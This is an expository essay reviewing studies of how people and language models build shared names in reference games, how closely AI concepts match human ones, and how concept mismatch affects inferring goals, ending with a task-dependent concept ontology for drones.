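Descriptions might get shorter because people are tired or careless, so researchers also check whether the shorter descriptions keep the old words. *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* uses a measure called relative lexical overlap. It compares the description of an item in one round with the description of the same item in the round before, leaving out function words such as "the" and "with":

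relative lexical overlap = (content words shared with the previous description) ÷ (content words in the current description)

Suppose a director first says "the tall round basket with small handles and a dark rim", which has seven content words. In the next round the director says "the tall basket with the dark lid", which has four. Three of those four ("tall", "basket" and "dark") were in the first description, so the overlap is 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75. If the director had said "the tall basket" instead, the overlap would have been 2 ÷ 2 = 1.

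Other studies use Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of shared words by the number of distinct words across both descriptions. "The tall basket" scores only 2 ÷ 7, or about 0.29, even though both its content words come from the earlier description. Someone who repeats the full description word for word scores 1 on both measures, so high overlap doesn't imply a pact. Jaccard similarity in particular gives people lower scores for shortening their descriptions, which they normally do in reference games.

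### People and GPT-5.2 with the same baskets

The basket study tested every combination of people and GPT-5.2 in the roles of director and matcher. The director saw 12 baskets in order and described them one at a time in a text chat. The matcher had the same baskets plus a few extras, and either partner could write as much as they wanted. The final data cover 89 pairs, and each pair played four rounds with the same baskets in new orders.

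| Director | Matcher | Pairs | Change in accuracy per round (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 32 | +4.0 |
| Person | GPT-5.2 | 22 | −1.1 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.2 | Person | 17 | −15.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 18 | −5.3 |

Human pairs started at about 80 percent correct and finished above 90 percent, using fewer words each round. One pair settled on "scary rodent" for a basket after the matcher supplied some of the wording. Another person called a basket "the one we worked hard on last time", which only their partner would have understood.

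Pairs of GPT-5.2 started higher, at about 92 percent, but fell to 77 percent by the last round, and they used around three times as many words as people. When placing a basket, AI matchers often repeated the director's whole description, where a person would write "got it".

Accuracy fell most when GPT-5.2 directed a person. These pairs started at about 85 percent and lost 15 points a round, ending with fewer than half the baskets right. After the first round, GPT-5.2 sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order, which would lower the score even if the names were good. It also kept adding new words to its descriptions. Some people asked it clarifying questions at first and then gave up. When a person directed GPT-5.2, the pairs started with the lowest accuracy of any combination, did not improve, and needed the most words and turns.

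The set-up probably made GPT-5.2 look worse than it had to. The researchers turned its reasoning off so that it would reply quickly, although the prompt had it write brief notes before each message. In follow-up games between copies of GPT-5.2 with reasoning on, accuracy in the last round was between 92 and 100 percent. The researchers ran each of these settings no more than twice. Accuracy did not rise steadily, so they saw no sign of growing common ground, but a pair that starts above 90 percent has little room to improve.

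GPT-5.2 could read the transcript of earlier rounds but could no longer see the pictures from them. It might read that "the tall hamper" had come up before but be unable to check which basket that was, while a person would remember. Zeng, Paige and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*, kept the earlier pictures available, marked to show which placements had been right. They ran 40 sessions between copies of GPT-5.2 or of the newer GPT-5.5, and accuracy was high in every condition. They also changed other details, but the missing pictures are a likely cause of much of the decline in the AI pairs. Their sessions included no people, so they don't show how much keeping the pictures would reduce the larger decline with human matchers.

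### Good partners for their own kind

AI pairs did far better in a tangram game in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026). Each pair went through the same ten figures five times, swapping the roles of director and matcher after every turn. The matcher could not ask questions, but after each guess both partners saw which figure the director had meant and which the matcher had picked. The AI was GPT-5 with a low reasoning setting, and nobody told the human players what kind of partner they had.

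| Pair | Accuracy, first to last block | Words per description, first to last block | Descriptions by analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% to 93% | 20 to 6 | 68% |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% to 99% | 58 to 56 | 5% |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% to about 70% | about 30 in the last block | 24% |

Copies of GPT-5 got barely more than half the figures right in the first block, so they evidently did not understand one another from the start. They learned to, and became more accurate than the human pairs. But they hardly shortened their descriptions, and they mostly described the figures by their geometry, whereas a person would say that a figure looked like a dancer. By the last block, their descriptions overlapped with earlier ones about twice as much as those of human pairs did. Part of that difference comes from the measure. Jones and colleagues used Jaccard similarity, which falls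 when a description gets shorter, even if all the remaining words are reused, and the human descriptions were getting shorter.

A 56-word description can serve as a name for a language model because the model can look back at every word in its context. If the director repeats the description almost exactly, the matcher can find the earlier copy and check which figure it went with. A person reading a paragraph about triangles would find this much harder.

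Independent evidence suggests that models can use a pair's history in this way. Tan, Prystawski and colleagues (2025), in *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision–language models*, gave four open models transcripts of tangram games between people and had them guess what the director meant. The models' accuracy was about 0.8 when they saw earlier turns of the same game, but only 0.3 to 0.5 when they saw turns from other games. They also did badly when the researchers kept the same game but removed every earlier mention of the figure. So the models were using what these players had called that figure, not just getting better at tangrams in general. Their mistakes matched human mistakes only weakly, which suggests that they found the answers differently.

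If models can learn from a partner's history, it is harder to explain why the mixed pairs did so poorly. One clue is that most directors reused more of a description if it had worked the last time, but GPT-5 did so detectably only with another copy of GPT-5, not with a person.

Jones and colleagues then tried to remove the differences in style. They wrote a "humanlike" prompt that told GPT-5 to use analogies, to be very brief and to get briefer as the game went on. With this prompt, messages in its games with people were about as short as those in games between people, with a similar mix of analogies and geometric descriptions. GPT-5 also reused descriptions more often after a success. About 59 percent of its partners took it for a person, roughly what guessing would produce, compared with 12 percent for the ordinary prompt. Accuracy improved a little, but accuracy and overlap in wording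 both stayed well below the levels of human pairs. Two copies of GPT-5 with this prompt used short names and achieved high accuracy together.

Jones and colleagues conclude that partners need similar habits of interpretation before they can build names together. This would explain the pattern well, because if a person and GPT-5 tend to see different figures as "the leaping dancer", shortening the phrase won't help. Some results from the basket game also fit this explanation. When the researchers paired GPT-5.2 with a different company's model, accuracy in the last round ranged from 8 to 63 percent, well below what two copies of GPT-5.2 achieved. Each pairing played only one or two games, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that the difficulty comes from a mismatch between partners rather than something special about humans.

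Weak vision could also contribute, since GPT-5 did poorly at first even when its partner was another AI. All of these models are older than the best ones of late 2026, so the size of the gap may have changed.

Zeng and colleagues used their 40 sessions to test how much the prompt matters. In an "implicit" prompt, they asked the models to be concise but informative. In an "explicit" one, adapted from the humanlike prompt, they told directors to use just one or two words in later rounds. Under the implicit prompt, GPT-5.5 used about 710 words a round and GPT-5.2 about 1,250. The explicit prompt cut these totals by 76 and 63 percent, respectively. Under the explicit prompt, GPT-5.5 went from about five words per basket in the first round to under three in the fifth, reused its earlier wording completely, and still placed 97.5 percent of the baskets correctly.

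Zeng and colleagues doubt that GPT-5.5's names, such as "rect picnic" and "bunny red eye", are pacts, though they look a lot like them. A short name between people normally shows that both have accepted a way of seeing the thing, whereas GPT-5.5 shortened its names because its prompt instructed it to. The two prompts also differed in required format and in their instructions for interacting, so the instruction to be brief may not explain the whole effect. But the implicit prompt did include a request for concise messages, and the models still failed to infer that a shared history would let them say less.

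### A control for shared history

Partners can use the same words without having influenced each other. Two strangers who separately describe a fire engine, for example, will probably both say "red". To find out whether partners have influenced each other, one needs to know how similar their wording would have been if they had never met.

Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, estimated this by building artificial pairs. They matched a round from one real pair with a round from another that concerned the same target and came at nearly the same point in the game. As far as possible, the two rounds also had a similar number of turns and the same outcome. Each artificial pair combined one speaker from each round, so both speakers had experience with the figure but not with each other. If partners build names together, real pairs should share much more wording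 than artificial ones.

The study compared 42 human pairs from an existing collection of spoken games with 45 pairs of GPT-5 on a high reasoning setting. The players had to identify one of 20 pieces on a board. GPT-5 succeeded in 95 percent of rounds and people in nearly all. But GPT-5 used about 59 tokens (words or pieces of words) per turn, compared with about 7 for people. Late in their games, people used around 30 percent as many content words per round as at the start, while GPT-5 still used about 90 percent as many.

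Among people, shared wording depended heavily on a shared past. About one turn in five contained a phrase that both partners used, and the odds were nearly seven times higher in real pairs than in artificial pairs, whose members had never interacted. Copies of GPT-5 matched each other just as well whether or not they had played together, with a proportion of 0.979 for real pairs and 0.982 for artificial ones.

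The 98 percent result is better explained by what the copies of GPT-5 had in common before the game began than by cooperation during it, though without the control it would have looked like extraordinary cooperation. In Clark's terms, GPT-5 resembles a member of a community whose members all describe things alike, so it needs very little personal common ground. This works only when the partner is another copy of GPT-5. A person doesn't have the same training and would need the adjustment that the copies could skip.

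This measure leaves little room for a difference to appear, because a turn of 59 tokens will almost always contain some phrase that the other speaker also used, so both figures are close to the maximum. A finer count of how much wording recurred was slightly higher for the real GPT-5 pairs than for the artificial ones in the middle of the games. Wang and colleagues accept that a shared past may have had a marginal effect.

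GPT-5 also had fewer chances to develop names. The researchers ended a session as soon as a director gave away the target's label, so GPT-5 pairs referred to each piece fewer than two times on average, compared with about four for people. But people usually shortened a description by its second mention, so having fewer chances probably doesn't explain everything. The instructions didn't press anyone to be brief, but the effort of talking discouraged people from going on, and GPT-5 had no comparable reason to keep descriptions short.

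### Training a model to shorten its names

If GPT-5 is long-winded because nothing penalizes it for using extra words, a natural remedy is to add a penalty during training. Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) did this with Gemma 3, a small open model with 12 billion parameters, in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*. They trained it on simulated games between two models, so they needed no recordings of people developing names together.

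1. A speaker model and a listener model see the same four pictures, and the program picks one as the target.
2. The speaker writes four different descriptions of the target, based on the pictures and the game so far.
3. The listener makes a guess from each description.
4. The program finds the shortest description that led to a correct guess. It records that this description is better than every longer one and every one that failed.
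5. The program adds one of the four attempts to the history at random, and the game goes on to the next target until it has played 20 turns.
6. After many such games, training makes the speaker more likely to produce the preferred descriptions.

Suppose the target is a photograph of a man with a kite, and the four descriptions are "a man in a red jacket flying a kite on a beach", "a man in a red jacket", "red jacket" and "kite". The listener guesses correctly from the first three but gets "kite" wrong because another picture also has a kite. The program then ranks "red jacket" above the other three because it is the shortest description that worked.

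The procedure only compares descriptions written for the same turn, so it doesn't directly reward the speaker for using fewer words than it used earlier in the game. Early on, a very short description is likely to fail because the listener has never heard it. Once the listener has seen which picture "red jacket" refers to, those two words, or even one of them, may be enough. The shortest description that works should tend to get shorter as the partners build up a history, and the speaker can learn to take advantage of this.

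The trained speaker then played with people, who read each description and clicked on a picture. Over a game with photographs, its messages became 41 percent shorter while success rose by about 15 percent. With tangrams, they became 29 percent shorter and success rose by 27 percent. By the fourth repetition of a picture, the listeners also responded 52 percent faster with photographs and 35 percent faster with tangrams. Like people, the model dropped words like "the" and "with" more readily than nouns and adjectives.

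Vaduguru and colleagues also trained speakers on only half of the goal, either success or brevity. The speaker trained only for success was more accurate than the main model, but its messages were much longer and grew by another 7 percent during the game. This makes sense, because extra detail seldom causes a wrong guess and so is seldom penalized. With the speaker trained only for brevity, a simulated listener's accuracy fell to nearly chance, because the training didn't reward keeping the word that told the pictures apart. A short name is useful in a reference game only if the partner can still tell what it refers to, so neither half of the goal is enough alone.

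*Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) instead trained language models on natural examples of people shortening their references. The models improved a good deal, even on tasks unlike the training data, but still fell short of people. According to the paper, people shorten names to save effort while still being understood, but the models had learned only to imitate the pattern. The simulated games gave Gemma a version of those incentives, although outside training it still faced no penalty for using more words.

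Three differences between the studies could explain why Gemma succeeded and GPT-5 failed with human partners. Gemma's task was much easier, since its listeners chose among four pictures and GPT-5's among ten tangrams. Gemma was also always the speaker, so it never had to understand a name that a person had invented. And before the tangram games, Vaduguru and colleagues had adapted the model's vision using people's descriptions of such figures. It had therefore already learned something about how people see them, which is what Jones and colleagues think GPT-5 lacked. No experiment has separated these explanations.

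People are an inconsistent standard. In the same games, some human speakers never settled on short names and kept coming up with new descriptions, and their listeners took longer to respond. Messages can also be too short. Vaduguru and colleagues warn that a model recommending a product might persuade someone quickly by leaving out an important fact.

### Does a short name show a shared concept?

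"The ice skater" could express a concept, because someone who sees the figure as a skater can work out which part is the leg and which way the figure is facing. But the phrase could also be just a label, like the ID numbers that people borrowed from GPT-4.1 in the block puzzle. "ID0" is short, stable and unambiguous, but it doesn't describe the piece.

A correct choice in a reference game shows that the partners link the name to the same item in that set, but not whether they have the same concept of it. Clark and his son would pass such a test on the beach just by saying "that shell", though one saw it as a snail shell and the other as a conch.

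Some of the evidence goes a little beyond matching tags. In one photograph game, two of the pictures had kites, so Gemma stopped mentioning them and kept the features that distinguished its target. People make a similar adjustment when they switch from "shoe" to "penny loafer". But a reward for short, successful messages would produce this behaviour even if the model had no richer view of the picture. The mixed pairs of Jones and colleagues are more informative. They used the right kind of phrase and still often chose the wrong figure, so the way each partner saw the figures seems to have mattered.

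A better test would change the items after a name had settled. Suppose a pair has agreed to call a figure "the ice skater", and the experimenter adds a similar figure with one leg raised higher. If both partners see the original figure as a skater, they could call the new one "the other skater" or "the one kicking" and expect to be understood. If they had only attached a phrase to a picture, they would have to start again with a long description.

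The AI experiments described here all kept the same items throughout a game, so they measured how well partners reuse a name, not how well they apply it to new items. A pilot and a drone could do well at such a game by agreeing to call one landing site "the near one". The name would pick out that site every time, but neither partner could tell from it whether a new site counted as near.

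## How closely AI concepts match human ones, and what a mismatch costs

Lynn and colleagues would expect the pilot and the drone to classify new landing sites differently, because they think human concepts adapt to a person's goals while AI classes stay fixed. On their account, a machine also treats its classes as objectively correct and assigns each observation to exactly one. It treats a bad fit as noise, whereas a person may respond by seeing the thing differently.

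They give no measurements for this contrast, and it contains two claims, either of which could be true without the other. A machine's concepts might resemble human ones and still be rigid, or be flexible and yet group things in ways no person would. Other researchers have measured both resemblance and flexibility.

### Comparing concepts three at a time

Researchers study a person's concept of a dog by looking at how it relates to other concepts, because they can't inspect it directly. In the odd-one-out task, people see three things and pick the one that is least like the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) describes the start of a large collection of such judgments about 1,854 everyday objects. The third object provides a context for comparing the other two. People might pair a tomato with milk if the third object is a table, because both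 are food, but perhaps not if it is wine, because milk and wine are both drinks.

The collection has since grown to 4.7 million judgments from 12,340 people. That is still less than half a percent of the billion or so possible triplets, so researchers fit a statistical model to fill in the rest. The usual one, which *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) also uses, gives each object a score of zero or more on each of several dimensions. To get the similarity *S* of two objects, one multiplies their scores on each dimension and adds up the results. The more similar a pair is, the more likely people are to keep it together and reject the third object:

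chance of keeping a pair together = e^*S* for that pair ÷ the sum of e^*S* for all three pairs

Suppose a dog, a horse-drawn cart and a canoe have made-up scores on just two dimensions. The dog scores 2 for "animal" and 0 for "vehicle", the cart scores 1 and 1.5, and the canoe scores 0 and 2. The cart and the canoe then have a similarity of 1 × 0 + 1.5 × 2 = 3, which makes the dog the likely odd one out. Now suppose a picture of a deer is also in view, and it doubles the weight of "animal" and halves that of "vehicle".

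| Pair kept together | Odd one out | Similarity | Chance | Similarity with the deer | Chance with the deer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and canoe | Dog | 3 | 71% | 1.5 | 7% |
| Dog and cart | Canoe | 2 | 26% | 4 | 91% |
| Dog and canoe | Cart | 0 | 4% | 0 | 2% |

The pictures come from *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026). With the deer in view, people rejected the canoe, while a model that ignored the deer rejected the dog.

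To compare a person with a machine more broadly, researchers make a similarity matrix for each, which is a table of how similar every pair of objects is (1,128 pairs for 48 objects). They often measure similarity by how frequently a pair stays together across many third objects. They then correlate the two tables, and a correlation of 1 means that the similarities rise and fall together perfectly. The method compares only the relations among concepts, so it works even if the machine and the brain store concepts differently.

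### Broad agreement, with gaps

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, gave the same 4.7 million triplets to two AI systems. Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 saw pictures, as people had, and ChatGPT-3.5 read descriptions. The researchers then fitted 66 dimensions to each system's choices, the same number already known for people. Thirty-one of ChatGPT's dimensions and 42 of Gemini's correlated above 0.4 with a human dimension, a fairly lenient standard. Most of the systems' dimensions were easy to name, such as "animal-related" or "food-related". A simple program that used the dimensions to sort objects into 18 categories was right 83 percent of the time with ChatGPT's, 78 percent with Gemini's and 87 percent with people's.

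People had dimensions for red, white and black that the models lacked. ChatGPT divided things more finely by meaning, for example separating frozen treats from hot drinks. Between 3 and 8 dimensions per object were enough to account for ChatGPT's choices, compared with 7 to 13 for people's. In some triplets, a person chose by colour while ChatGPT chose by what the objects were for.

Both systems are old, but a stronger model trained only on text showed a similar weakness. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, gave Llama 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and had it supply the word for each. They used the model's internal state at that point as its representation of the concept. These representations predicted 52 percent of people's odd-one-out choices.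 Guessing would get 33 percent right, and because people often disagree with one another, even an ideal model could get only about 68 percent. Llama's score was therefore a little more than halfway between guessing and the best possible score. It did worst where people had relied on colour or texture, which is unsurprising for a model trained without images.

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, see a deeper difference in how language models represent typicality. They collected 1,049 items in 34 categories from 1970s psychology experiments in which people had rated how good an example of its category each item was. They then clustered the items with an algorithm, using the vectors (lists of numbers) that represent words inside more than 40 language models. The clusters matched the human categories fairly well, at about 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1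 is perfect. The models did poorly on differences within a category. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, so if a model represented typicality as people do, its vector for "robin" should be closer to "bird" than its vector for "penguin" is. In most models, the closeness of items to their category had a correlation below 0.2 with the human ratings.

Shani and colleagues explain the difference as a trade-off between compression and meaning. They score any way of grouping items by

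*L* = *I* + β*D*

where a lower score is better. *I* is the number of bits of information that an item's group gives about which item it is. With eight items in two groups of four, *I* is 1 bit, and with every item in its own group it is 3 bits. *D* is the spread within groups, measured as the average squared distance of an item from the centre of its group, and β sets how much the spread counts. Large groups keep *I* low but tend to lump unlike things together, which raises *D*. The models' clusters always scored better than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" detail because it helps them reason flexibly.

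This conclusion goes well beyond the measurement. The clustering algorithm looks for groups with little spread, which is half of what the formula rewards, so we should expect its groups to score better than categories that people formed for other purposes. A model's score also wasn't clearly related to its performance on a general knowledge test.

The typicality result is harder to dismiss, but it depends on distances between vectors, which can be a poor guide to how a model behaves. Du and colleagues compared vector distances with behavior in Qwen2-VL, a small open model that accepts images. Its odd-one-out choices had a correlation of 0.70 with the human similarity matrix, while its internal distances had a correlation of only 0.42. Shani and colleagues' method cannot be used on models whose vectors are not public, such as GPT-5 and Claude.

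Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, relied on behaviour instead. They asked each of 77 open models 35,000 questions about which of two objects was more like a third, drawing on a set of 128 objects. Instruction tuning, which is training to follow requests, best predicted a human-like pattern. More capable models generally matched people better, but GPT-5.4 matched them less closely than some much weaker open models did.

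FastText, an older and far smaller system that gives each word one fixed vector, also did notably well. Since a system with completely static concepts can score well on this test, the results are limited as evidence about the contrast Lynn and colleagues drew, and measuring flexibility requires a test that changes the context.

### Do a machine's concepts move with context?

A language model first represents a word as a fixed vector, which each layer of the network then adjusts to the surrounding words. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) measured this adjustment for about 1,000 words. They put each word into a neutral sentence and then into sentences that drew attention to a specific aspect of it, such as its category, a typical situation or the feelings it evokes. They recorded how far and in which direction the word's vector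 moved.

A context moved the vectors of different words in different directions, rather than adding the same shift to every word. The most common direction accounted for only 7 to 15 percent of the variation. Concrete words moved in more uniform directions than abstract ones, and words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less. The movements in one company's model helped to predict the movements in another's.

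These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that machine concepts are static, but they don't show that the concepts move as human ones do, because Hu and colleagues compared the models' movements with one another and not with people's.

Xu and colleagues used Llama's representations to predict human ratings for 52 combinations of a category and a feature, such as animals rated by speed. The median correlation was 0.82, and 48 of the 52 were above 0.5. The weakest was for clothing rated by age. These results suggest that the same representation supports different orderings for different purposes, which is at least a simple form of situated categorization. A cheetah, for example, ranks at the top of animals for speed but nearer the middle for size.

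The contrast fits image models better, because many of them turn a picture into the same vector whatever else is in view. Born and colleagues used judgments from people who saw nine pictures and chose the two most like the one in the centre. They took three image models, each in an ordinary version and one already adjusted to match human judgments, and trained a small addition that changes the weights according to the central picture, much as the deer did in the example. For all six, the addition predicted people's choices better than a version that ignored context, by up to 15 percent. The addition is simple, so a fixed vector needn't be a permanent obstacle. But the context here is only another picture, and Born and colleagues leave a person's goals, which decide what counts as "near", for later work.

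Lynn and colleagues' claim therefore holds for one common kind of image model but not for AI in general, because language models have concepts that shift with context. Whether language models can also blend concepts into new ones is disputed, but the answer doesn't affect this conclusion.

### What a good average can hide

In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, Hong, Shao and Feng (2026) had 20 people and five language models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, rate 766 words on ten dimensions such as space, time and emotion. The words came from stories that one person had told to 22 listeners while a scanner recorded their brain activity. The researchers then tested how well each set of ratings explained the similarity between the storyteller's brain activity and the listeners'. Overall, the models' ratings predicted this similarity about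 as well as people's did. But the two sets did so in different ways, differing most in animacy, emotion and how social a word is. A team that used a model to pick out distressed callers would depend on those dimensions, and could not see the differences from the overall result.

Models also match people less well on concepts' sensory features. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues compared models with people on about 4,442 concepts. Models without grounding failed to recover the features tied to the senses and movement, though they did recover others. Image input doesn't remove the problem entirely. In *Human and machine perception of material similarities*, people and GPT-4o, which accepts images, chose the same odd one out among materials 47 percent of the time, against 33 percent by chance. GPT-4o was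 more consistent than people, so its disagreements with them probably weren't just random errors.

How closely a model's concepts match human ones can also depend on the test. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) measured the same concepts with three tasks: listing features, judging triplets, and rating the similarity of pairs. Similarities based on a model's feature lists explained 78 percent of the variation in those based on people's triplet judgments, but similarities based on its pair ratings explained only 14 percent. People's answers were consistent across the three tasks. Models have improved a great deal since 2023, but the gap between choices and internal distances in Qwen2-VL suggests that results on one test may still poorly predict results on another.

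Most of these tests also don't ask anyone to use the concepts in a task. Studdiford and colleagues acknowledge that triplets capture only one facet of what a model knows and leave open how it uses that knowledge. A pilot and a drone could choose the same odd one out for every combination of road, river and runway, and still disagree about whether a flooded road is a place to land.

### Inferring a goal through the wrong concepts

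The disagreement about the flooded road would probably come to light as soon as one of them mentioned it. A mismatch is harder to catch when a machine silently uses its own concepts to work out what a person wants. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, analyse this problem in inverse reinforcement learning, a method in which a program watches someone act and infers the goals that would make those actions sensible. The goals take the form of a reward function *R*, which scores each action in each situation. By Bayes' rule,

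P(*R* | path) = P(path | *R*) × P(*R*) ÷ P(path)

P(*R*) is how plausible those goals were beforehand, and P(path | *R*) is the chance that someone with those goals would take the observed path. To calculate that chance, the program needs *T*, which describes what each action leads to. It usually assumes that the person plans with the same *T* it uses.

People often plan with a simpler picture, which Rane and colleagues call a construal and write as *T̃*. Someone who hasn't noticed a bike lane may stand in it while waiting to cross the road. A program that assumes the person sees the lane could conclude that he wants a bicycle to hit him. Their remedy is to infer the goals and the construal together:

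P(*R*, *T̃* | path) = P(path | *R*, *T̃*) × P(*R*, *T̃*) ÷ P(path)

In their example, Alice wants coffee and can choose between a bakery and a fast food restaurant. Suppose an observer sees her make three trips in different parts of town. On the first, both places are on open streets and she goes to the bakery. On the other two, she could reach the bakery only by cutting through an unlocked building, and she goes to the fast food restaurant.

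This example uses made-up numbers to compare what each method would conclude. If both places seem reachable, Alice goes to her favourite with probability 0.9. If only the restaurant seems reachable, she always goes there. The four possible explanations are equally likely at the start.

| Alice's favourite | Does she realise she can cut through? | Chance of these three trips |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 |
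| Bakery | No | 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Fast food | Yes | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 |
| Fast food | No | 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1 |

An observer who assumes that Alice knows about the unlocked buildings considers only the two "yes" rows and is 90 percent confident that she prefers fast food (0.081 out of 0.09). An observer who considers all four rows is 83 percent confident that she prefers the bakery (0.909 out of 1.09).

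The result depends on the first trip. From the other two alone, the second observer would give the bakery a probability of 36 percent, and more trips like those would never raise it above 50 percent. Joint inference can avoid false confidence, but it can't recover a preference that the person has had no chance to show.

Rane and colleagues tested both methods on simulated walkers in grid mazes. Blue blocks stood in the way, but some had notches, marked by lighter squares, that a walker could pass through. Some walkers used the notches, and others treated each whole block as an obstacle. The two methods did about equally well with walkers who understood notches. When a walker didn't understand them and so could seldom reach the goal it preferred, the ordinary method assigned high confidence to the wrong preference, while the joint method identified the right one.

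They also give an upper limit on how much worse a program can do if it learns a person's goals while ignoring the construal:

loss ≤ γ × *R*max ÷ (1 − γ)² × largest mismatch

Here *R*max is the largest possible reward and γ is the weight on the future. If *R*max is 1, the part before the mismatch is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99, so the possible loss grows quickly as the future gets more weight. A high limit doesn't mean that a loss that large is likely. But the last term is the largest mismatch between *T* and *T̃* for any action in any situation, not the average. By this measure, a machine could share nearly all of a person's picture of the world and still risk a serious mistake, which similarity scores averaged over thousands of objects can't rule out.

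### Do people reason this way?

To find out, Rane and colleagues showed 100 people replays of the same paths. For each walker, participants said whether it realised that notches were passable and whether it preferred the pink goal to the yellow one. In three of the four scenarios, 98 or 99 percent identified the preferred goal correctly. In the hard scenario, where the walker preferred pink but didn't understand notches, 70 percent did. People's answers about preferences correlated at 0.97 with the joint method's and 0.76 with the ordinary method's.

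Those correlations rest on only four scenarios, so the difference between them is weak evidence by itself. The 70 percent result is more informative because the ordinary method got that scenario wrong. However, the instructions had told participants that walkers might overlook the notches and that a goal might therefore seem out of reach. The experiment shows that people can take another person's construal into account when someone points out the possibility, but not how often they do so unprompted.

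It is also debatable how much of this concerns concepts. A walker who treats light and dark squares alike as "obstacle" has different concepts from one who separates them. But Alice may have an ordinary concept of a door and not know that this one is unlocked. Several of the real cases in Rane and colleagues' list are like this, such as people who don't apply for financial support because they have never heard of it. Both kinds of case are equivalent in the mathematics, because either one changes what the person expects an action to lead to. In practice they need different fixes. Telling Alice that the door is unlocked would be enough, while someone who doesn't distinguish the squares first has to learn to see the difference.

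### Must concepts come before values?

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, go further and argue that people and AI systems must align their concepts before anyone can attempt to align their values. Values concern how to treat things, and two parties can hardly agree on that if they sort things into different categories. A young child who sees juice poured from a short, wide glass into a tall, thin one will think there is now more juice, so the child and an adult may find it hard to agree on fair shares. Similarly, an image classifier learned to apply the word "wolf" to the snow in the background of its training pictures, so an instruction to protect wolves would not have had the intended effect on that system.

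They also warn against taking fluent language as proof of shared concepts. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" and point at a rabbit. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and the speaker's behaviour would fit both. The warning is fair, but it also applies to people, who still manage to communicate.

A value concerning wolves requires some way of picking out wolves, but that doesn't mean engineers must finish aligning concepts before they start on values. The joint method in the 2023 paper learns both at once, and in Alice's case each helps to reveal the other. Her trip to the bakery shows that she likes it. Her later trips suggest that she hasn't realised she can cut through the buildings, but only given that she likes the bakery. A program that had to settle her concepts first would have discarded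 its best evidence about them. The order in the paper's title is therefore too strict, even by the paper's own method.

Partial agreement may also be enough. Rane and colleagues themselves note in the 2024 paper that one person may think of a red, sweet apple and another of a green, tart one, and that the two can still talk about apples without trouble. Similarly, if the child and the adult both want equal shares of juice, they can pour it into identical glasses, and the child doesn't need to grasp volume first. Some differences may even help a team, if members with different concepts notice different things.

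When people and AI systems settle for partial agreement, it is hard to know which disagreements are harmless. In the mazes, the walker's failure to understand notches misled the ordinary method only when it kept the walker from the goal it preferred. An observer who had seen only the other scenarios would have had no reason to suspect a problem. People deal with this by adjusting their concepts as they continue to talk and work together, and Rane and colleagues want AI systems to do the same. This seems more realistic than trying to align concepts completely in advance, though it depends on the partners noticing a mismatch before it does damage.

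The pilot and the drone could easily have such a mismatch. Suppose the pilot keeps the drone half a mile from a target because its long-range receiver works well there, and thinks of that distance as near. If the drone's software still has a concept of "near" that suits a short-range camera, it may infer that the pilot wants to stay away from the target. Watching the pilot hold the same distance for another hour wouldn't correct the error, because the pilot would do that under either explanation. The software could probably correct it by asking the pilot whether half a mile is near enough.

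## Giving a machine concepts that depend on the task

Lynn and colleagues designed ECCO, short for Embodied Common Concept Ontology, so that a drone's software could work out what "near" means from the mission, without burdening the pilot with the question each time. An ontology here is a structured catalogue of concepts, and "embodied" means that a thing's meaning to an agent depends on the agent's senses, abilities and goals. Lynn and colleagues even call it a fallacy that objects have intrinsic definitions. Their design doesn't need so strong a claim, since whether a runway is long enough can depend on the aircraft even though the runway's length does not.

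### From positions to concepts

ECCO doesn't fly the drone. It is a component that the drone's other software (the "agent") can consult, and a typical exchange goes like this:

1. The agent senses a scene and converts it into vectors, each of which gives the direction and distance from one object to another.
2. ECCO compares the vectors with its stored concepts and returns the name of one that fits, such as "echelon formation".
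3. The agent can then use the name to request a position. If the commander wants the drone in echelon, ECCO calculates where it should be relative to the commander's aircraft and returns that as a vector.
4. The agent turns the vector into a flight manoeuvre.

Each concept in ECCO is a type, in the programmer's sense of a kind of data with its own procedures. Numbers, for example, are a type that a computer can add. The type "between" has as its parts an object in focus and two or more reference objects. Each reference object is also an entry in the catalogue, with attributes for its expected direction and distance from the object in focus. The value of each attribute is a probability distribution. Its mean is the ideal value, and its variance sets how far an observation can depart from the ideal before it becomes a poor example. Distances are relative to the size of the objects, so one definition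 can cover small drones that fly close together and piloted aircraft that fly farther apart.

People tend to talk about space in this relational way. According to research reviewed in *Reference-Based Manipulation* (2026), they say that a cup is next to the keyboard without giving the distance in centimetres, and what they mean by "near" depends on the shape and function of the reference object. The paper advises designers to expect such instructions and have the system work out the measurements. Scaling by size solves part of this problem, but function is harder to account for because it depends on what someone wants to do.

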